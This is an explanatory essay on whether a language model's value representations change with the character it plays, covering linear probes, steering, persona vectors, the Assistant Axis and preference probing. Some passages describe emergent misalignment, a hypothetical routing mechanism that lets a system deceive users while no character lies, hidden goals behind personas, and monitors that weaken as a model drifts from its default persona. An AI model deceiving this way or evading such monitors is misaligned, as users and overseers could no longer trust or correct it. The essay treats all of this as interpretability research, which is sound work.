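# Do a Language Model's Values Depend on the Character It Plays?

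## What does it mean to say that a model's values depend on the character it plays?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. When the text is a conversation, a good continuation is what the next speaker would say, so the model writes the lines of a character. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude play a helpful assistant by default, but the same models can write the lines of a pirate, a Victorian naturalist or a murderer if a user asks.

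These characters express different values. The assistant recommends returning a wallet found in the street, while the murderer keeps the cash. That difference is unsurprising, since novelists also write characters whose values differ. The puzzle is about the computation behind the model's answers. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and researchers have found patterns in those numbers, called *value representations*, that track whether an act is good, right or preferred. The term excludes patterns that track only descriptive facts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ice cream, which a model might represent as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative).

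Suppose one of these patterns marks returning the wallet as good while the model plays the assistant. When the model plays the murderer instead, the pattern might still mark returning the wallet as good, might mark keeping it as good, or might no longer distinguish between the two.

### How a model comes to speak as an assistant

Developers train a model in two stages. In *pre-training*, they give it a huge collection of books, news, code and forum posts, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it computes) so that it predicts each next token well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model cannot do this well without learning about people. In their example story, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like that, a model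 needs to represent in some way what Linda and David each want. Pre-training therefore leaves the model able to represent many different characters, rather like an author with a large cast.

Developers can get a crude assistant out of such a model just by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's turns. In *post-training*, they adjust the weights further so that the model writes those turns the way they want. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, list the usual methods: fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of good behaviour. Researchers call a character that a model simulates a "persona", and the one produced by this training is the *Assistant persona*.

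According to Marks and colleagues, a model can still play many characters after post-training, which mostly refines one of them, the Assistant, and makes it the default. A statement such as "the model prefers honest work" could therefore describe either the Assistant or the underlying network, which could as easily produce another character's words. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, draws a testable consequence from this view, crediting the philosophers Dung and Thormann. If the apparent mental states belong to the character, switching characters should change what researchers measure inside the model. Researchers can switch characters through instructions in the context (a *prompted persona*) or by training a new character into the weights (a *fine-tuned persona*), and the two methods may affect the model's internals differently.

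### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model is a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called the *activation*, for each token. Most experiments on value representations use the *residual stream*, the vector that passes from layer to layer as each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description. For example, if the stream holds (2, 1, 4) and the next layer adds (1, 0, 0), it becomes (3, 1, 4). Real activations have thousands of entries.

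Suppose that, with the Assistant active, the activation is (3, 1, 4) at the end of "Return the wallet" and (1, 3, 4) at the end of "Keep the wallet". From keeping to returning, the first number rises by two, the second falls by two, and the third doesn't change, perhaps because it reflects the mention of a wallet in both sentences. A *direction* is a line in activation space along which a concept appears to vary. The candidate direction for value here is (1, −1, 0). The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts in this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, on which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, on which nearly all are. Research on value representations needs only the weak version.

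A *probe* is a simple formula that reads a property off an activation. Probes are usually linear, which means they compute a score w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. With w = (1, −1, 0) and b = 0, returning the wallet scores 3 − 1 = +2 and keeping it scores 1 − 3 = −2. Researchers find w and b by collecting many activations with known labels and using regression to fit the labels as closely as possible. The labels can be judgements, such as true or false, or they can come from behaviour. Gilg and colleagues had models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a number to each task that summarised how strongly the model favoured it, and trained a probe to predict that number. They call the resulting w a preference vector.

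An even simpler method, the *difference in means*, takes the average activations for examples that have the property and subtracts the average for examples that lack it. With one example on each side, this gives (3, 1, 4) − (1, 3, 4) = (2, −2, 0), the same line as before. If every good act in the set involved a wallet and every bad one a knife, the third number would differ as well, and the "value" direction would partly reflect the difference between wallets and knives. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of this kind of contamination when researchers extract directions from limited data.

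A probe only reads activations, so its score may be accurate even if the later layers don't use the information. To find out whether they do, researchers intervene by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. For example, adding 2 × (1, −1, 0) to the activation for "Keep the wallet" turns (1, 3, 4) into (3, 1, 4). The probe's score rises from −2 to +2, and the later layers compute as though the text had recommended returning the wallet.

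Steering results can also mislead. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) shows that the direction that best detects a concept can differ greatly from the one that best induces it, even where a linear operation can do both. And a direction that can change a model's decisions may be only part of what usually produces them. Gilg and colleagues could shift a model's choices by adding their preference vector, but Williams points out that deleting the same direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged.

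### Why anyone wants to find a value concept

The question matters partly because of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the researcher John Wentworth proposed a shortcut. It assumes that a capable AI ends up with an internal concept of human values, or of another suitable target such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the AI contains a general-purpose search process that finds ways to reach whatever goal it receives. Developers could then locate both and make the concept the goal of the search, rather than hope that training had instilled the right goal. Wentworth granted that either assumption could fail and that somebody must still choose the right target, and some commenters doubted that trained models contain such a search at all. The plan also needs a concept with a stable meaning.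 If what a language model means by "good" changes with the character it plays, developers would have to work out which character's concept they had found.

### Three hypotheses

In the wallet example, a researcher has trained the probe on the Assistant, where "return" scores +2 and "keep" scores −2. The researcher then prompts the model to play a villain, who keeps the wallet, and applies the same w and b to the new activations.

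Under the hypothesis of a *fixed value concept*, the model represents acts as good or bad in the same way whichever character is active. The scores are still +2 for returning and −2 for keeping, but the rule that turns scores into choices changes with the character. The Assistant chooses the act with the high score, and the villain chooses the one with the low score. The model therefore represents the villain's acts as bad while writing them.

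If the model has a *character-relative value concept*, its characters share one evaluative direction, but what scores high on it depends on the character. "Return" now gives the activation (1, 3, 4), which scores −2, and "keep" gives (3, 1, 4), which scores +2. Like the Assistant, the character chooses the act with the higher score. A high score means something like "good according to whoever is speaking".

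*Separate value concepts* would mean that the villain's evaluations lie along a different direction from the Assistant's. Suppose the villain's activations are (2, 2, 2) for "return" and (2, 2, 6) for "keep". The Assistant's probe scores both at zero. A probe trained on the villain, with w = (0, 0, 1) and b = −4, would score them −2 and +2. It would score both of the Assistant's activations at zero, because their third number is 4.

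### What each hypothesis predicts

The table sets out what an experimenter should see when applying the Assistant's probe and the Assistant's direction to the villain.

| Test | Fixed | Character-relative | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for return / keep | +2 / −2 | −2 / +2 | about 0 / 0 |
| Does the probe predict the villain's choices? | Only as far as the villain agrees with the Assistant | Yes | No better than chance |
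| Does the sign flip where the two disagree? | No | Yes | No, the gap closes |
| Effect of steering "keep" upwards | The villain becomes less likely to keep the wallet | The villain becomes more likely to keep it | None |

The first of these tests, transfer between characters, is easy to misread because even very different characters agree about a lot. Suppose the villain and the Assistant make the same choice in six out of ten pairs of acts. If the concept is fixed, the Assistant's probe will correctly predict six of the villain's ten choices. If the concept is character-relative, the probe will predict all ten, and if the characters have separate concepts, it will get about five right by chance. Six out of ten is above chance but gives no sign that the concept has adapted to the villain. Gilg and colleagues therefore first measure how far the two characters' preferences correlate, and count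 only the probe's performance beyond what that correlation explains.

A sign flip is stronger evidence because only one of the three hypotheses, the character-relative one, predicts it. A gap that shrinks without changing sign is harder to interpret. The villain may use another direction, the model may mix the patterns, or the probe may work less well on text unlike its training data.

Steering tests whether the shared direction has the same effect on both characters' choices. A null result can mislead here too, because steering may have no effect on the villain either when the characters use separate concepts or when the concept is fixed but the villain's choices don't depend on it. The method may also not suit the model. Gilg and colleagues got large effects on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and no comparable effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, although their probe predicted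 the larger model's preferences better. A null result under the villain is informative only if steering works under the Assistant.

Experiments on truth, which is easier to label than value, have found results close to two of the patterns. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and ran truth probes on false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers made it speak convincingly as that character but raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Prompting also changed the model's statements far more than its truth representation. These results nearly fit the fixed pattern, though falsehoods the figure would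 have believed still scored higher than falsehoods he would have rejected. How the model acquires a character also seems to matter. When the researchers trained the model on narrowly harmful examples until it misbehaved broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment, the scores of false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions, with nothing else in the context. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with inverted answers. On new questions, the probe scored the wrong answers as the factual ones, and a probe for ethics reversed in the same way. I would guess the two studies are compatible because Darwin holds particular false beliefs,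 while opposite day inverts every answer.

Research on personality traits hints at the third pattern, separate concepts. Researchers usually extract a direction for a trait such as assertiveness while the model is playing the Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that extracting it under other prompted characters gives a materially different direction. But a trait is not a value, and "different" could mean anything from a small angle between the directions to a right angle.

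### Why one character is not enough

All three hypotheses predict the same scores for the wallet when the model speaks as the Assistant, and differ only in what they predict when it speaks as another character. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted preferences over unseen tasks with a correlation of about 0.87 on Gemma and 0.94 on Qwen. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about preferences, but the correlations could have been just as high under any of the three hypotheses.

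One reason is that the Assistant is well behaved, so four things mostly coincide for it: what is morally good, what the current speaker prefers, what the Assistant in particular prefers, and what answer post-training rewarded. A probe trained on labels for any one of these will fit the others nearly as well, so we can't tell from its accuracy which one it tracks. Lampinen and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their opposite-day experiment, where their "factuality" probe may have been tracking which answer was the correct behaviour in context, which is normally the factual one.

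The geometry adds to the problem because the first two numbers swap places between the Assistant's two activations, (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4), so a probe can use either number or both and get the same scores. A new villain might have activations of (1, 1, 4) for "return" and (3, 3, 4) for "keep".

| Probe | Assistant: return / keep | Villain: return / keep |
|---|---|---|
| w = (1, −1, 0), b = 0 | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0 |
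| w = (2, 0, 0), b = −4 | +2 / −2 | −2 / +2 |
| w = (0, −2, 0), b = 4 | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 |

All three probes are perfect on the Assistant. When applied to the same villain, however, the first suggests separate concepts, the second a character-relative concept, and the third a fixed one. This kind of ambiguity can arise in real models. Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences in their training setting, and they claim only that a preference vector exists, not that it is the only one.

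Each of the three hypotheses describes a particular representation, so a single model can satisfy more than one of them. In the last example, the first number matches the villain's preferences, while the second still tracks what the Assistant would call good. A researcher who trained only the second probe in the table would see the score flip and could easily conclude that the model no longer represented returning the wallet as good, even though the second number still represented it that way.

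## How does a model represent the character it is playing?

Testing all three hypotheses requires comparing a model's activations when it plays one character with its activations when it plays another. A researcher therefore needs to know what it means for a model to play a character, and how to tell from the activations which character it is playing.

### The role-play account

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite goals, and rocks with none, but have no goals themselves. The essay calls a model trained to predict text a *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*. Simulacra can have incompatible goals, appear in the same scene, and disappear when it ends. A model that only predicts can therefore simulate agents with any goals, and can make them as competent or as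 foolish as the text requires, up to the limit of its own ability.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) adds that the model doesn't pick a character in advance. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one, and only keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits. Similarly, the opening lines of a conversation are consistent with many characters, and each new line rules some of them out. On this view, the simulator has no beliefs or preferences of its own, so a chatbot that starts threatening its user is continuing in the voice of threatening people from its training text, not revealing its true self.

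Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have had only pre-training, and took no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters. Marks and colleagues address both post-training and representation. In their persona selection model, each post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and rewarding a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code also makes other malicious behaviour more likely. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably not a kind and competent assistant. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of malice, and the broad misbehaviour doesn't appear. That result is hard to explain if training simply reinforces outputs, because the outputs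 are essentially the same in both cases.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the models. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Most features carry over from pre-training, and one comparison found that fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model. They warn, however, that inherited features may just be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much carries over.

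### Is there one agent behind all the characters?

The rival view comes from a popular cartoon of a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature, wearing a mask. In this view, the network itself has goals, possibly inhuman ones, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Marks and colleagues call the opposite extreme the operating system view, in which the network is a neutral engine and only the characters it runs have goals.

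*Simulators* argues against a hidden player on the grounds that a model that *wanted* to predict text well should try to make future text easier to predict and should resist being switched off. Pre-training gives it no reason to do either, because it learns by predicting text that already exists and its outputs have no consequences. That seems right for pre-training, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some of the model's own outputs. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with no pre-training have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character to imitate. They still expect post-training to rely mostly on characters, because a network that can already simulate people can easily fit the new data by simulating a character. They think this could change as developers do more post-training.

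One intermediate possibility is that the network might have a mechanism that switches between characters, which Marks and colleagues call a router. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character says anything insincere, and a researcher who examined only the characters would miss the deception.

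One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's own lines. The user's turn describes a coin flip, with a harmless task for heads (a probability question about dice) and a horrible one for tails (a script for poisoning a city's water). It breaks off at "it came up", so the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has to finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, whereas the base model it came from was usually close to 50%. A believer in the shoggoth can say that the network has acquired preferences of its own. But training on the Assistant may instead have affected everything the network writes, including other people's lines, and Marks and colleagues don't think the result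 decides between these explanations.

The dispute has some bearing on the search for a value concept. If there is an agent behind the characters, it could have values that no character expresses, and editing the Assistant's values might not change the agent's. But a model without such an agent could still have a fixed value concept. Even a simulator with no goals has to represent what most people regard as good to write a villain whom the other characters condemn.

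### Extracting a persona vector

The role-play account could be true even if no researcher could locate a character in the activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to look for one trait at a time. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, lay out the steps, here with the trait "evil":

1. Write one instruction that asks for the trait and another that asks for its opposite. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used five phrasings of the instruction and 20 questions, which gave 100 responses per trait.
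2. Let the model answer under each instruction. One question concerns a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside. The evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.
3. Have a second model score every response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and throw out the failures. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to traits such as altruism, keeps a pair only if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one less than 50.
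4. Average the residual-stream activation at a chosen layer over all the tokens of each response, then over the responses of each kind, and subtract.

The result is v = h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ is the average activation for evil responses and h⁻ is the average for harmless ones. This is the difference in means from the wallet example, with whole responses in place of single sentences. The responses need scoring because models often refuse the instruction or follow it badly, and counting a harmless reply as evil would pull the two averages together. The procedure needs only a description of a trait, so researchers can easily repeat it, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits.

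The evil vector may partly reflect topic rather than character, since evil answers mention theft more often than harmless ones do. Two Anthropic results make this less likely. Adding the vector to a model that had no evil instruction made it start talking about unethical acts. The researchers also wrote system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that encouraged or discouraged evil to varying degrees, and activation along the vector, measured before the model wrote anything, predicted how evil its response would be. Both results are for small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and mainly for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

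### A map of 275 characters

A character such as a pirate may be brave, greedy and funny, and no single trait vector captures that combination. Lu and colleagues therefore extracted a vector for each character in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from *gamer* and *editor* to *oracle* and *hive*, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under each prompt they put the same 240 questions to the model, which gave 1,200 responses per role. One question was how the character views people who take credit for others' work. They collected another 1,200 responses from the default Assistant, using neutral instructions or none.

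A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model had fully taken on the role, partly taken it on while still identifying as an AI, or not played it at all. The researchers averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, so one role could yield two vectors. They ended up with between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model.

They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the vectors differ most, then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining difference, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among the characters. That is a small number for vectors with thousands of entries, so the hundreds of characters differ from one another in relatively few ways. But when Lu and colleagues analyzed ordinary Assistant replies from a chat dataset, the whole persona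 space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects what a reply is about and how its sentences are built.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The researchers measured how closely each role's vector lined up with the component in each model, and these figures correlated across roles at above 0.92 for every pair of models. Agreement fell quickly after the first component. Qwen and Llama had similar second components (0.89), running roughly from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, but Gemma's was different. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56.

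The default Assistant sits almost at one end of the first component. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it is 0.03 from the nearer end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other nine of the top ten components. This suggested to the researchers that the first component roughly measures how Assistant-like a character is.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. Its *cosine similarity* with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They recommend the direct definition because the first component of a new model may not line up with the Assistant.

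Steering a model along the axis also changes the character it plays. An unsteered Qwen model told to be a debugger still gives its name as Qwen and says that a laboratory at Alibaba developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering produced mystical or theatrical speech. Researchers can also use the axis to detect persona drift within a conversation.

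The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default, but shows very little about the values of the character the model has moved towards. The roles *angel* and *demon* lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon than after playing the angel.

### How much of the Assistant remains in a role?

Lu and colleagues' category of partial role-play raises a problem for experiments that change the character with a prompt, because a model told to be a pirate may be playing the Assistant playing a pirate. *The assistant in disguise* investigates this in two small models, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break an activation down into a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The study compares the default Assistant, four role-played personas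 and characters in stories the model was writing.

When the researchers strengthen certain features, a role-played persona becomes more like the Assistant and starts asking whether it can help, or mentions that it is an artificial construct. Nearly all of these features have no effect on characters in stories when strengthened. In Gemma, the features were active in an average of 83% of the Assistant's samples, 51% of the role-play samples and only 2% of the story samples. In Llama, the figures were 74%, 56% and 0.03%. The model therefore seems to use some of the Assistant's features when it role-plays a pirate, but not when it writes about one in a story.

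This may be evidence of an actor that persists behind the character, or some of the features may simply go with replying to someone, whichever character is replying. The model was replying to a user in the Assistant and role-play conditions, but narrating in the story condition. Either way, the result complicates the choice between the three hypotheses. If a model prompted to play a villain still represents returning the wallet as good, that may be because it has one concept of value for every character, or because the Assistant is still partly present.

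### Characters before the Assistant

If the persona selection model is right, the directions that distinguish characters should exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. Because base models don't follow instructions, the researchers gave them openings to continue, such as "My job is to". When they steered towards the Assistant, more continuations described the work of supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants, and far fewer mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" shifted towards "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". The axis seems to begin as a direction for helpful people, to which post-training adds the idea of being an AI.

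Lu and colleagues also fed the base Gemma the answers the post-trained Gemma had written in character, and found almost the same principal components. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them, but not that it could have written them as well.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked earlier still, at 17 checkpoints saved during the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They replaced the usual instructions with a description of a character, Alex, who intends to cause harm, and posed each question as a situation Alex was in. Working persona vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, but they may exist earlier, since the method needs responses coherent enough to score. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. The researchers attribute this difference to evil being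 common online and behaviourally simple, whereas a joke takes more skill.

Vectors from these early checkpoints could also steer the finished, post-trained model, which is good evidence that post-training doesn't build the traits from scratch. It does weaken some of them. The evil and sycophancy effects fell mainly during direct preference optimisation, where developers train on pairs of better and worse answers. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave qualitatively similar results.

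The earliest vectors, however, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pre-training, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Two directions can therefore be far apart and still push a model's behaviour the same way, which matters when interpreting comparisons between characters.

### Does a trait keep its direction when the character changes?

The simplest possibility is that the model adds a character's contribution to a trait's. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1, 4) for an assertive Assistant and (1, 1, 4) for an unassertive one, a difference of (2, 0, 0). If playing a pirate adds (0, 5, 0) to every activation, the assertive pirate is at (3, 6, 4) and the unassertive pirate at (1, 6, 4), so the difference is still (2, 0, 0). The pirate's contribution cancels out in the subtraction, however large it is. A researcher could then extract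 the trait once, from the Assistant, and use it for every character.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found different directions under different personas, which shows that the persona changes the difference between assertive and unassertive itself. It is as if the pirate's two activations were (2, 7, 4) and (1, 6, 4), changing the vector to (1, 1, 0). The changes were consistent across traits and personas, so they are unlikely to be noise. More dissimilar representations also went with differences in how steering changed behaviour and how well probes worked. A monitor built on the Assistant may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from the Assistant, which is when people would most need it.

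It's less clear that the model has a different *concept* of assertiveness for each character. An assertive pirate and an assertive consultant write different sentences, and an average over response tokens will reflect that difference. The two vectors may also share a large component. In the toy example, (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, so steering the pirate with the Assistant's vector would still move it part of the way. This case falls between one shared direction and fully separate ones, and the OLMo results suggest that even much less similar directions can have related effects.

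In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied ethical views as well as personality traits. They gave three models statements that someone with a given view or trait would or would not endorse, covering five ethical theories, four political positions and five personality traits. The models' activations for the different groups of statements separated most clearly in the final third of the layers. In the last layer of Llama3-8B, they then searched for the entries of the activation vector that best distinguished statements matching each view or trait from those that didn't.

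The five ethical theories (virtue ethics, cultural relativism, deontology, utilitarianism and moral nihilism) shared 719 of the 4,096 entries (17.55%). The political positions shared 9.42%, and the personality traits 7.62%. Each ethical theory had 15 to 57 entries that no other theory shared, compared with 84 to 227 for each political position. The model also distinguished poorly between some of the theories. When the researchers tried to pick out deontological statements from the other ethical ones, fewer than half of the statements they selected were deontological. Nihilistic statements were much easier to pick out.

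Shared entries don't show that the theories share a moral concept and fill it in differently, as in the character-relative hypothesis, because representations can use the same entries and still have different directions. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) use the same two entries but are at right angles, so a probe for one would be useless for the other. Cintas and colleagues describe the overlap as polysemanticity, meaning that the same entries contribute to several representations. Their models also only processed the statements, and a model can recognise a utilitarian's opinion without speaking as a utilitarian. To find out whether the representation changes when the model does speak as one, researchers have to give it the role and test its choices in that role.

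## Do different characters share one representation of what they prefer?

Gilg and colleagues ran this kind of test by training a probe on the Assistant's choices between tasks, then applying it unchanged while the same model played a mathematician, a slacker, a sadist and several other characters. In an earlier abstract, on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, they described the preference representation as "largely shared" across personas. In the current version of the paper, from October 2026, they conclude only that some preference information transfers across prompted personas.

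### From choices to a preference score

The researchers showed a model two tasks and asked it to choose one and complete it. The 6,000 tasks included real requests from chatbot users, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set two values against each other. They summarised the choices by fitting a *utility* to each task, a number μ that obeys this rule:

P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

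Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference into a probability. Suppose writing a short story has a utility of 1 and writing a phishing email has a utility of −1. The difference is 2, so the model should choose the story about 98% of the time. A difference of 0.5 would give 69%, and no difference would give 50%. The researchers fit the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Adding the same number to every utility changes no prediction, so they compare characters by correlating their utilities. The choices are fairly stable. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, utilities from repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones.

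To train the probe, Gilg and colleagues gave the model each task on its own and recorded the activation at the token that ends the user's message. The model had nothing to choose between at that point. They then found w and b by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (w·xᵢ + b − μᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

where xᵢ is the activation for task i. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. The second term matters because an activation in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 entries and the researchers fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks. With more weights than tasks, countless versions of w would fit the training data perfectly, and most would be useless on new tasks.

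### Telling a valuation from a description

A probe can predict a model's choices without detecting how much the model values each option. If the Assistant usually picks mathematics, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its choices well, even though being about mathematics is a descriptive property. Gilg and colleagues call a representation *evaluative* if it passes three tests. Changing the representation should change what the model chooses. A task's score should change when the model's preference for that task changes. Finally, a high score should mean the same thing across contexts, so that things with little else in common can all score as good.

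They also needed to know how well a probe could do from the text alone. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write stories about characters who felt them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) showed that static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers wherever it appears, reproduce much of the evidence that such directions can be decoded. A story about a desperate man contains words that tend to occur near "desperate", even if the writer avoids the word itself. This criticism doesn't apply to the steering results in *Emotion Concepts*, where adding a "blissful" vector to activities raised Claude's preference for them and adding a "hostile" one lowered it.

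Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe, on the same utilities, using Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a *text encoder* that turns a passage into a vector summarising its content. The probe on the model's own activations predicted the utilities better, and the gap widened when the researchers left a whole topic out of training. On the omitted topics, its predictions still correlated with the utilities at r = 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, which a probe that only detected mathematics could not have achieved.

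Results from the base version of Gemma complicate this. In the earlier research report, a probe on the base model scored 0.63 at predicting the post-trained model's preferences on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the post-trained model itself and 0.35 for one on a small text encoder. A base model has no Assistant whose preferences it could express. Pre-training may already teach a model to represent what the current character values, as the persona selection model would suggest, or it may teach rich descriptive features that post-training later uses to evaluate things.

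To test whether the probe's scores have a consistent meaning, the researchers applied it to true and false statements. Although the probe was trained only on tasks, it scored true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen.

To see whether scores follow preferences, the researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese". For tasks about the targeted subjects, the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. In a subtler version, they altered one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or disliked, for example, talks about AI. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task matching the altered sentence had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks. The other nine sentences and the tasks stayed the same, so the probe must have been responding to the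 new interest.

In the remaining test, steering, the researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. With the vector scaled to 6% of the typical activation's length, Gemma chose the task they had added it to about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task 1% of the time. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The earlier report had found a shift of only about 17%, on pairs where the model was already undecided. The difference may come from the choice of layer. The probe measures preferences best at layer 32, but steering works only between layers 17 and 26 and peaks at 23.

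### Does the score reverse for an evil character?

These results could hold only for the Assistant, or only for characters who differ from it in small ways, such as liking cheese. To test a character with very different values, the researchers wrote a prompt for Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a benign request on the same topic, and followed every request with a response that fulfilled it. They then read the probe at the end of each response.

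| Reader | Harmful minus benign, Assistant | Harmful minus benign, evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The Assistant's probe scored the harmful version well below the benign one, but slightly above it when the evil persona was active. Only the character-relative hypothesis predicts this sign flip. The text encoder received the same persona prompt and its scores didn't flip, so the content of the conversation is not enough to produce the reversal. The flip also doesn't occur with every unusual character. Under Aura, an AI persona that believes it has subjective experience, the gap shrank but the harmful version still scored lower.

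However, the reversal is about a quarter of the size of the original gap, and it appears clearly only in Gemma at the end of the response. At the end of the user's request, Gemma's gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse, and Qwen's did the same at both positions. As the wallet example showed, a shrinking gap could mean several things. Gemma may also not have fully adopted the character, since it sometimes breaks character under this prompt and answers as a harmless AI.

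Truth scores reversed more completely than harm scores. When the researchers told Gemma that it was a pathological liar, the gap between true and false statements, measured at the end of the user's message, went from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations. But the text encoder's truth scores also flipped when the prompt said to lie, so this reversal can occur without a model that has preferences. The harm result is better evidence, even though the effect is smaller.

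### Predicting another character's preferences

The harm experiment compares two kinds of task. To compare whole sets of preferences, Gilg and colleagues measured the utilities of fifteen prompted characters on Gemma, grouped characters with similar utilities and kept six: Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and the evil persona. The characters need to differ because a probe could easily transfer among six variations on one personality.

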